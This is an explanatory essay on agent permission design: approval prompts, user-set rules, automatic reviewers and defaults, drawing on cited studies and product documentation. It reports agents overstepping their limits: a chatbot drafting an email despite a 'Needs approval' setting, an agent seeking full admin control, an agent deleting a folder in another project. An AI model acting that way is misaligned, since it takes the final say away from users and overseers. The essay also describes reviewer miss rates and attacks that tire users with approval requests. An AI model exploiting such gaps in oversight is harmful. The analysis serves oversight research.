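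Under a stricter definition, the agent has to ask the user many more questions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded runs from two benchmarks under a policy of asking before any action the user couldn't undo exactly, and before possible data leaks. The policy would have required 1,904 approvals, about one for every five tool calls, compared with 1,895 for asking before every change. Sorting actions by reversibility therefore reduces interruptions only if the agent is allowed to take some actions without asking even though they can't be undone exactly.

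Designers can also make the action easier to undo. Horvitz recommended that an uncertain program do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. A travel agent could place a free hold on the flight instead of buying it, or choose a refundable fare if the extra cost is less than the expected loss. Users seem to value this protection. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, over half the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible.

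### How one prompt devalues the next

The rule treats each question separately, but if an added prompt makes the user less careful with later ones, its cost should include the resulting losses. In Anthropic's study, the catch rate fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 prompts, or roughly a quarter of a point per prompt. If 20 more prompts follow, each with $5.00 of expected loss at stake, a quarter-point drop in the catch rate adds $0.25 of expected loss in total. That is more than the $0.18 that the added prompt gained on its own. The calculation assumes that the prompts caused the whole decline.

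Hospitals and clinics have had this problem for longer. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in New York responded to more than a million automatic reminders about matters such as vaccines and screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. If each additional reminder caused that same 30% drop, three reminders per visit would produce more acceptances in total than four.

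The study was observational, and clinicians who see more reminders may differ in other ways. Accepting a reminder is also not the same as noticing it. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit even accepted more of the reminders, not fewer. Still, repetition seems to reduce acceptance, which fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. New reminders did not lose their effect over the following months. An agent that asks the traveller three times about the same hotel probably wastes more attention than one that asks three different questions.

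When one person supervises several agents, a question from one agent can also delay the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that can search for missing information, ask a shared human, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The human answers at most one question at a time. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that considers each task separately can always be optimal. An agent with other work left may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it continues. In the Lisbon example, the agent would ask about Friday evening while it compares hotels, rather than waiting until the fare is about to expire.

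Attackers could exploit the same limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on attacks designed to tire people with approval requests or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. The attacker would then lower d and raise q at the same time.

### Asking only when something looks risky

If questions burden the user and most actions are harmless, the agent could ask only when something looks wrong. It would need a way to detect problems, and its own model could do this. *SEAM* (2026) tested whether models that operate computers recognise harmful tasks. With reasoning switched on, the models judged that they should stop in 90–97% of harmful tasks and in 9–15% of harmless counterparts.

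If a detector flags 94% of unwanted actions and 12% of wanted ones, the user in the earlier example would see about 13 questions instead of 100 for 100 actions, one of them unwanted. A flagged action would have about a 7% chance of being unwanted, and asking about it would prevent $1.83 of expected loss even at a d of 5%. So a fairly crude detector can make questions worthwhile for an inattentive user, though it would miss 6% of the unwanted actions.

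Models do much worse in the middle of a task. When *SEAM*'s agents had to decide whether to confirm an action, they chose to stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks if the crucial fact was on the current page, but in only 2–14% if they had read it in an email several screens earlier. The invitation to Friday's dinner is a fact of the second kind.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, first released in October 2025) reports an experiment on how people respond to risk-triggered questions. The 450 participants, all US adults, supplied real personal information and marked what they didn't want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then sent five messages on each participant's behalf in a simulated work meeting or family discussion.

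The researchers compared nine groups of 50 participants, varying when the agent asked for approval and how much of the participant's information it could access. The agent asked for approval of every message, asked only when a detector found something sensitive, or never asked. It had access to all the participant's information, only the non-sensitive part, or none. Every group saw the same warnings about sensitive content, regardless of who controlled the sending.

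When the agent had access to everything, participants it asked only about risky messages felt more in control than those it asked every time, by 0.48 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval requests shift responsibility onto users and tire them. But when the agent had no access to secrets, 86% of the participants it asked every time felt in control, the highest share in the experiment.

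The evidence that risk-triggered questions helped people catch leaks is much weaker. For all 150 participants in the full-access groups, the agent's messages contained at least one secret.

| Full-access group | Recognised sensitive content | Removed at least one sensitive item |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about every message | 31 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Asked only about risky messages | 34 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
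| Never asked | 29 of 50 | Not possible |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking users only about risk helps them identify leaks. But only three more people identified the leak than in the group asked every time, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points worse to 24 better. The group that approved every message was slightly better at removing the leak, which is what protects the user.

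Users' feeling of control should be considered separately from their ability to catch errors, partly because the detector missed leaks. It raised only three false alarms, but it missed 61 of the 377 messages that contained a secret. In the group that was asked only about risk, the agent sent the missed messages without asking, which affected 21 of 50 participants. The experiment may overstate the detector's accuracy, because the researchers replaced 11 participants for whom it had missed a leak and never given a correct warning. In a later test on the same messages, a newer model missed only seven leaks but raised 106 false alarms.

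Zhang and colleagues also did not test long sessions with rare mistakes, where the case for risk-triggered questions is strongest. In their experiment, about half of the messages in the full-access groups contained a secret, so q was nearer 50% than 1%, and asking about all five messages was hardly enough to cause fatigue.

### What the rule leaves out

The probabilities are not known in advance. An agent's estimate of q is least reliable when the agent has misunderstood the user, because the same misunderstanding makes the action look wanted. The value of d varies between people and tasks, and it can rise with practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes measuring d by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user catches. A product could then estimate d for each user, though each planted error would use up some of the attention being measured.

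The rule also counts only the user's gains and losses. If the agent falsely claims a student discount, the traveller pays less and the airline bears the cost, so under this rule the agent might go ahead without asking. Adding the airline's loss to L would help, but a large enough saving could still outweigh it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's method to current agents, bars an agent from taking any action the user hasn't authorised, however large the expected benefit. The same kind of fixed limit should apply to lying on someone's behalf and disclosing another person's secrets.

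Finally, people value making some decisions themselves, like the workers who wanted to keep creative tasks. For those decisions, c can be negative because the user values being asked. The traveller might gladly leave the hotel emails to her agent but want to tell her friends herself that she is coming to their wedding, even if the agent would have written the same words.

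## Which works best: approving each action, setting rules in advance, or an automatic reviewer?

The Lisbon traveller can control the £212 payment to the airline by answering a permission prompt when the agent is ready to pay, writing a standing rule before the agent starts looking for flights, or leaving the check to an automatic reviewer.

### One payment under each design

If a user approves each action, an agent booking her flight fills in the airline's form, shows her the airline and the amount, and waits for her answer. She is deciding about a specific flight, but she also gets a prompt for every hotel form and email.

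If she sets rules, she decides before the agent has found any flights. She might let it spend up to £250 on a single booking, require it to ask before spending more, and forbid it to buy insurance. When the agent tries to pay, the software applies the rule that covers the payment, so the £212 fare goes through without a prompt. If her rule for all spending had been "ask", she would have received the same prompt as someone who approves each action.

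An automatic reviewer would compare the payment request with her instructions and a list of dangerous kinds of action. She asked for a trip under £700, so a £212 fare from a well-known airline would probably pass. If the reviewer flags an action, some products block it and tell the agent to find another way, while others ask the user.

The Friday flight could pass all of these checks, because none of them takes the dinner into account. A rule that she must land by five on Friday would stop it, but she would have to remember the dinner to write that rule, and if she remembered it, she could have mentioned it in her request.

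The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for agents that buy things, supports both approving each purchase and setting rules in advance. When the user is present, she sees the final checkout and approves it. When she is away, the agent can buy whatever meets the conditions she approved earlier. AP2 stores her authorisation as a signed record, so any change to it can be detected. This would help her in a dispute over what she agreed to, but if she authorised any flight under £250, the record also covers a late flight, even if she didn't want one.

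Other products don't let agents make payments at all. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits the browser agent from making purchases in any mode, so the traveller would have to press the payment button herself.

### Switching and combining

Users can switch between these designs in the middle of a task. Claude in Chrome has a drop-down menu with manual approval, automatic review and no checks. In Claude Code, the user presses Shift+Tab to move between modes. If she leaves automatic review while the reviewer is still checking an action, Claude Code normally discards the verdict and asks her to decide. GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, has a menu option called "assisted" permissions (Rojas, *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*, 2026).

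She can also combine rules with a reviewer. Anthropic's documentation sets out the order in which Claude Code decides about an action, apart from a number of exceptions:

1. If one of the user's rules covers the action, that rule decides.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code allows the agent to read files and to edit those in its working folder.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way.

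A "never" rule holds in every mode, even when the user has switched off the other checks. An "ask" rule still prompts the user while the reviewer is on. Claude Code suspends very broad "allow" rules during automatic review because they would let the agent avoid the reviewer. It restores those rules when the user returns to manual approval, so a forgotten permission can become active again. Rules for commands depend on how the agent writes the command, so a different command with the same effect may escape them.

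In Claude in Chrome, users set rules by website. A user can permit all actions on a site, but the agent will still ask before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information there. The settings page lists approved sites and lets the user withdraw each approval.

### When a setting doesn't do what its name suggests

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, along with five commercial agents. It sorts the proposals by how the user states a rule, how the system translates the rule into a form it can apply, and what enforces the rule when the agent acts. In some proposals, users pick from a fixed list or write in ordinary language, and in one they can write their own code. In five, users state nothing, and a model predicts the permissions from the request and its context.

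Twelve of the proposals reduced the work of setting permissions, eleven had formally defined rules, and twelve enforced them without relying on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three. The aims conflict because a rule like "don't send anything private to strangers" is easy to write, but either the user has to define "private" and "strangers" or a model has to guess. Michael and Roesner still think a system could meet all three aims, since several proposals already meet two.

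Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial agents were better at this, but they tended to offer a choice between frequent prompts and a reviewer that users could hardly see or adjust. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and had no way to approve one in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

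In the most worrying case, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though email drafts were set to "Needs approval". Its log showed the step as requiring no approval, and Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the researchers' request. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chooses "Needs approval" reasonably believes she has kept the final say. The only stricter setting was to block the tool. Michael and Roesner could not inspect the agents' internal workings, and they tested the agents mainly in May and June 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

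### An experiment with 113 users

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied how people use the three designs. The sample, after exclusions, was 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions set over one day, including sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. The session took about 11 minutes.

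The day's instructions called for 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task, whether or not they were harmful. These were calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly that the user was travelling, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

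The first group allowed or refused each action. The second group had an automatic reviewer, which let eight actions run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Claude Sonnet 5 had judged each action for the reviewer before the study began. The third group set rules before the day started, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. All three groups saw the same plain description of each action.

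| | Approving every action | Automatic reviewer | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. In Yan's adjusted figures, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with the reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from approving every action remained statistically significant. All three groups let the assistant complete most of the work it was supposed to do.

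Yan had expected rules to save time. They saved 13 seconds compared with approving every action, but that difference could easily be chance. The saving might grow over a longer period, because a user sets rules once but has to keep answering approval prompts.

Most of the overreach under users' rules happened after users approved it at a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules prompted participants about the other 199. Participants approved 133 of those, bringing the number of overreach actions that ran to 148.

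They also approved each of the seven actions more often than the other groups did. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 74% of people with "ask" rules agreed, compared with 35% of those who reviewed each action individually.

Some of that gap arises because participants with a "never" rule for private information didn't receive the request, which left a more permissive group to answer it. But this can't explain all of it, because even with every automatic block counted as a refusal, 60% of overreach went ahead under users' rules, compared with 40% when people approved every action.

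Yan's experiment can't show what else made people more permissive. The number of prompts probably wasn't the cause, because people with the reviewer saw about as many but approved fewer cases of overreach. Perhaps participants who had just written rules felt they had already made the important decision. Some may have understood "ask me first" to mean "yes, as long as you tell me".

The reviewer's result is weak evidence about reviewers that block actions, because this one only chose what to show the participant. People made every decision about overreach in that group too. If the reviewer had refused all ten actions it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 requested actions, including the traveller's ride to the airport.

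### Why people avoid firm rules

Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to behave in eight examples, two for each category. In 22 cases, a participant answered "do it automatically" to both examples in a category or "never" to both. Only 11 of those pairs of answers led to a matching rule. Later, participants received prompts for 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said they would never want. They approved 24, and about half the group approved at least one.

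Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. Someone who says she doesn't want an assistant reading her messages is stating a preference, but if she chooses "never", she commits to refusing requests she hasn't seen, including any she might welcome. If she chooses "ask", she avoids that commitment but has no limit in place when the agent wants to read her messages to "fill in some details".

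The four broad categories made it harder to commit to "allow" or "never". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, and an "allow" rule would have let the AI buy the lounge pass. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any requested action, but 23 of the 35 participants, who couldn't know in advance what would come up that day, chose "ask".

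Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, so a participant who reads about the insurance and decides it is worth $12 lowers the protection score. At least 84% of the people asked in every group approved the call to the airport, and many probably thought it was helpful. It is more troubling that people let the assistant read messages they had just said were off limits, though even they may have changed their minds for good reasons.

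Participants in all three groups gave high ratings for how much control they had, and the ratings did not differ reliably, even though the groups blocked very different amounts of overreach. The ratings therefore don't show which method works best.

The study has other weaknesses. Yan is its only author, and it had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board. No real money or private data was at stake, so participants may have approved actions more freely than they would in their own accounts.

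Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group alone after the initial random assignment. These late recruits didn't create the result, since the gaps were wider without them, at 25.0 points between rules and approving every action and 19.0 between rules and the reviewer. But the original sample had only 16 people in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. Random assignment with equal odds would rarely produce such a small group. If more people gave up or failed the exclusion checks in the rules group, which had an extra set-up step, those who remained may have differed from the other participants.

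A real product would also have to recognise which actions a rule covers. In the experiment, Yan assigned the categories by hand. In a separate test, a model classified 120 tools, many deliberately difficult, from their names and descriptions. A simulated "never" rule then missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

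### Narrower rules, offered at the right moment

If broad categories put people off, narrower rules might work better. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces Conleash, a system that offers such rules when the agent asks for permission. Suppose the agent wants to email a booking form to the hotel. An ordinary prompt might offer "allow once" or "always allow", and "always allow" would let it email any file to anyone. Conleash would let the traveller limit the permission to certain files and recipients.

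Conleash describes each action by where the information comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does. One approval covers later actions within the same limits, and Conleash asks the user again if an action exceeds them. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, and these override any permission they grant.

Li and colleagues tested Conleash with 16 people who used AI agents. Each completed three tasks with Conleash and three with ordinary prompts. Participants chose a reusable permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Those permissions let Conleash approve 41.9% of the agent's actions without asking. Fifteen participants preferred Conleash, and they were more confident about what they had allowed, giving a median rating of five out of five rather than three.

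In three further tasks, participants wrote 48 prohibitions, and Conleash applied 45 of them correctly. The ones it could not interpret were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos".

Yan's participants, by contrast, left most decisions for later. Conleash's narrower options may explain the difference, but so may the timing, because its users had a specific request in front of them and knew at least one case their rule would cover. The participants and tasks also differed. The comparison shows that people will grant narrow permissions more readily, but it doesn't show that they refuse more unwanted actions. Conleash also needs a model to analyse each action, which took 4.69 seconds on average, although Li and colleagues expect storing results in advance to remove most of the delay.

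Yan suggests a similar approach in which the agent learns from the user's answers to prompts, but the user confirms each rule. If a user has approved several messages to the same person, the agent could offer to stop asking about that person and keep asking about everyone else. This partly addresses Salerno and colleagues' warning against treating approvals as preferences when the user is tired of prompts, but a tired user may accept the proposed rule just as quickly.

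### What an automatic reviewer checks and what the user sees

Products with automatic reviewers differ in what they check and in what happens when an action fails review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer for Codex that checks only requests to leave the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking.

| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Actions that the user's rules and the built-in permissions don't settle | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Requests to run commands, use file locations or open web addresses |
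| If an action fails the check | The agent looks for another way | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user | The user decides |
| When repeated blocks bring the user back | After three in a row or 20 in total, prompts return | After three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews, the agent stops its current work | Does not apply, as the user decides each time |
| What the user can do about a block | Approve the action so that the agent may retry | Approve one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse | Approve or refuse the request |

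Claude Code's reviewer blocks actions such as permanently destroying files that existed before the session, sending sensitive data outside and changing shared systems. It reads the user's messages and most of the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the contents of files and web pages so that hostile text in them can't influence the reviewer's decisions. The reviewer may therefore be unable to tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it.

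The user can also set limits in the conversation. If she tells the agent to wait for her review before it publishes something, the automatic reviewer blocks publication until she lifts the limit, even if the agent treats her review as finished. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, and the limit can be lost if the message that set it is removed. Anthropic recommends a "never" rule for any limit that must hold.

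Permission given in conversation has to be more precise. The user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which files the agent may delete. Her permission normally covers one action.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the user and adds the action to a list. The user can usually see which kind of rule the action broke but gets no written explanation. Actions that the reviewer allows run without a prompt, so the user would have to look through the trace to find one the reviewer should have blocked.

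Automatic review can spare the user most approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval without the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three reached the user. The breakdown doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were right.

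Both companies have also measured how often their reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what employees authorised, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent was overeager. In adversarial tests, both reviewers stopped most attacks but sometimes approved actions they should have refused.

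Anthropic says its automatic reviewer, which has a 17% miss rate, is "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully. Its browser guide also advises users to watch closely or return to manual approval when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers suggests that most people don't check every action carefully before approving it, so an automatic reviewer could still reduce harm in practice. To look for evidence of this, Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

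Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least seven on a ten-point scale, where seven corresponds to damage such as deleting records from a company's live database. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

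But Anthropic did not assign people to manual approval or automatic review at random. Users who chose the reviewer may have been more experienced, or may have used it for safer work and kept manual approval for live systems. In that case, the sessions with manual approval would contain more serious harm even if the two designs protected people equally well.

The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 sessions with manual approval and 40 of every 1,000 with the reviewer. At rates of 6.3% and 2.4%, manual approval would have about 0.6 serious cases per 1,000 sessions and the reviewer about one, so manual approval would have fewer. These flagging rates are invented, and comparing the overall safety of the two designs requires the real ones. A fair test would randomly assign similar users to one of the two designs and count the harm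 in all their sessions.

### Does stopping dangerous actions protect what the user wanted?

There is a good case that an automatic reviewer protects user control as well as safety. Deleting the wrong files or leaking private messages is usually both dangerous and unwanted. Anthropic also instructs its reviewer to treat the agent's own choices as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case inside the company, an employee asked for permission to view billing data, and the agent tried to obtain full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the attempt because the employee's request did not justify that much access.

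Yan's reviewer also provides some support. It allowed three messages that the task called for but flagged the unrequested call to the airport and the public post, so it could distinguish requested communication from overreach. For spending and deletion, however, it flagged every action, including the ones the user had requested, which partly explains why it caught every case of overreach.

Evidence against using an automatic reviewer comes from Anthropic's examination of the cases its own reviewer missed. The reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. An earlier approval or a vague request was enough to cause this error.

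An action can also exceed the user's permission without looking dangerous. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and counted 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Code's reviewer stopped six of them, or 2.1%. In one session, an agent with permission to work on one project deleted a folder in another, and the reviewer treated the deletion as a routine file operation.

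Conleash caught 278 of the 291, but the comparison favours it heavily because Li and colleagues labelled the sessions using Conleash's own definition of a limit. They also say that the low figure for Anthropic's reviewer reflects what Anthropic designed it to do. Some of the 285 actions that reviewer allowed may also have been welcome. Still, the result shows that a check for dangerous operations reveals little about whether an agent has stayed within earlier permissions.

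The late flight is even harder for a reviewer to catch, because the traveller did ask for a flight and this one fits her budget. Claude Code's reviewer would not see the message about Friday's dinner, because Anthropic doesn't show it what the agent reads. OpenAI's reviewer can see such material but is meant to prevent leaks, destruction and similar harm. Claude Code's automatic review mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so the agent is less likely to ask when she needs to arrive.

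A reviewer can therefore help keep an agent within a request, but users can't rely on it to supply a preference they left out. For the Lisbon trip, the traveller could leave the hotel forms to the reviewer and set a firm spending limit, because she already knows her budget. She should approve the flight herself, from a prompt that shows the arrival time and refund conditions.

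## What do default settings decide for the user?

To split the Lisbon trip this way, the traveller has to find the agent's settings, understand them and change them. If she never opens the menu, the agent runs on its default setting, and the company that built it has decided how much she delegates.

### Why people keep the setting they start with

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep default settings. Changing a setting takes effort, even if it's only finding the right menu and working out what the options do. People may also take the default as advice from someone who knows the product better. And once a setting feels normal, changing it can feel like giving something up.

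*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. Uptake was on average 0.68 standard deviations higher when people had to opt out (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people chose yes or no, the difference averaged 27 percentage points. If 30% of users would turn on an automatic reviewer that is off by default, an effect of that size would mean 57% keep it on when it is on by default.

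The effect varied widely between studies. It was clearly positive in 46 datasets, unclear in ten and negative in two. Defaults had more influence on consumer decisions and less on environmental ones. They also had more influence when people seemed to take them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Making a settings page easier to find may therefore not be enough to weaken a default's influence. The researchers finished searching for studies in May 2017, so none of this evidence comes from people setting permissions for today's AI agents.

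*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that defaults had a bigger advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. Someone who installs an AI travel agent because she needs a flight tonight is likely to choose its settings in a hurry.

The 27-point estimate could also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. But they warn that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

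A wider dispute began in 2022 over "nudges", which are changes to how options are presented, including defaults. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated how many unfavourable results had gone unpublished and cut the average to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided.

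The research-methods blog Data Colada objected that an average across 447 different interventions means little. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variation among interventions is an important issue. They had acknowledged in their analysis that some nudges might work even if the average one doesn't.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that about 91% of the published effects are positive, yet its corrected models imply that nearly half the true effects are negative. These models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which means many negative results must have gone unpublished. If most nudges instead do very little and a few do a lot, the published results could look the same without those missing studies. Even under the corrected models, the effects in the expected direction average between 0.26 and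 0.44.

The debate continues, with Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reaching a similar negative conclusion about climate-related behaviour after correcting for publication bias in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. For agent settings, a sensible reading is that a default can have a large effect, but the 27 points can't be used to predict its size, and the products themselves are a better guide.

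### How ChatGPT chose a model for its users

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that decided when to send a question to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe GPT-5 as a single auto-switching system, although paying users could still select the reasoning model. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the previous menu of models a "very confusing mess".

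The launch also removed the older models. Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no transition period and that conversations begun with GPT-4o now opened in GPT-5. Users protested at once. Some missed a model they had treated as a friend or therapist, and many felt they had lost control. The next day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, a paid plan.

By 12 August, GPT-4o was back for all paying users, and people could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". OpenAI expected most users to want Auto. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that users could also hover over a button to see which model had written an answer.

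Soon after the launch, Altman reported that, with the router, the share of free users using reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. After that, they got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu.

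Altman's figures show how little people used reasoning models when they had to choose them. They don't show that people preferred fast answers, because many users did not know that ChatGPT contained different models. Some of the rise from 7% to 24% may also have come from deliberate choices rather than the router, because GPT-5 was new and Plus users could pick its reasoning model by hand.

The router's withdrawal has at least two explanations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a WIRED report in which an unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. Reasoning models also cost more to run, so the new default saved money for OpenAI as well as time for users.

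A fall in daily users is some evidence that people disliked waiting. It is weaker evidence about which answers helped them more, because someone who gets a good answer after three minutes may have no reason to come back that day.

Some of the users who complained suspected that OpenAI was using the router to save money by sending expensive questions to cheap models. Altman's figures are evidence against this overall, but the router could still have given more reasoning to people who had never asked for it and less to subscribers who used to select the strongest model for everything.

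OpenAI said it made the December change "to maximize choice". Free users could still ask for reasoning, but they could no longer let ChatGPT decide when to use it. A switch to turn the router on or off would have given them more choice than removing it did. In March 2026, OpenAI gave paying users such a switch, under the menu item "Configure".

A company can also change what a setting does without changing its name. ChatGPT's "Standard" and "Extended" settings control how long a reasoning model thinks. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for Standard, the default, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also reduced the time for Extended by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. For those 25 days, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking time than before, although their menu still showed the same setting.

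In September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro users too, except for safety. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users now choose how much reasoning the model does, from "Instant" upwards, within the limits of their plan. Free and Go users get a fast, low-cost model and a "Think" button. Business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT add reasoning automatically. ChatGPT may also switch models when a user reaches a usage limit.

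So users now have to recognise hard questions themselves, which OpenAI built the router to do for them. This gives more control to people who know what the slider does. Someone who never touches it may get quick answers to questions that deserved more thought, and may not notice if the answers are fluent.

### Claude Code's new starting mode

Claude Code originally asked for approval of most actions unless the user changed the settings. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start with the automatic reviewer from 14 August. Users who had never set a default would see a notice and move to the new mode. Those who had set a different one might get one prompt asking whether to switch. Defaults pinned by a user or a team's administrator stayed in place.

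Anthropic at first kept manual approval as the default for Enterprise customers and for those who use Claude Code through its API or a cloud provider, so that administrators could review the change. Individual users had a week's notice, but only if they read the announcement. On 22 October, Anthropic said that automatic review would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

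Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists automatic review as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on all plans in recent versions. It recommends manual approval for "sensitive work" and "unfamiliar code". A newcomer working on unfamiliar code therefore has to switch from the default to follow Anthropic's advice.

Most users had already loosened the old default, by bypassing permissions or telling Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Changing a default takes effort, so it is better evidence of a preference than keeping one. These users wanted fewer prompts, but not necessarily this particular replacement. Some might have preferred narrower rules, or a prompt only for actions they couldn't undo.

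Usage data from after 14 August will make it harder to tell what people want, because the share of sessions with automatic review was bound to rise whatever users thought of it. The share of people who go back to manual approval would be more informative, but Anthropic did not give that figure in its announcement or its October update.

GitHub Copilot and Amazon's Kiro offer an automatic reviewer as an option alongside manual approval. Before Claude Code's default changed, both it and Kiro normally asked for approval before risky actions, but Claude Code users started sessions with all approvals switched off nearly twice as often as Kiro users did. The users, the tasks and the number of prompts all differ between the two tools, and any of these could explain the gap.

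### Whose interest does a default serve?

Anthropic had its own reasons to want fewer interruptions. It reports that users of automatic review at Team and Enterprise customers complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), and that longer unattended runs make its newest models more practical. Users may well want both. But the 25% difference may arise because these customers chose automatic review and more productive teams adopted it sooner. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the reviewer needs, which removed one reason to switch it off.

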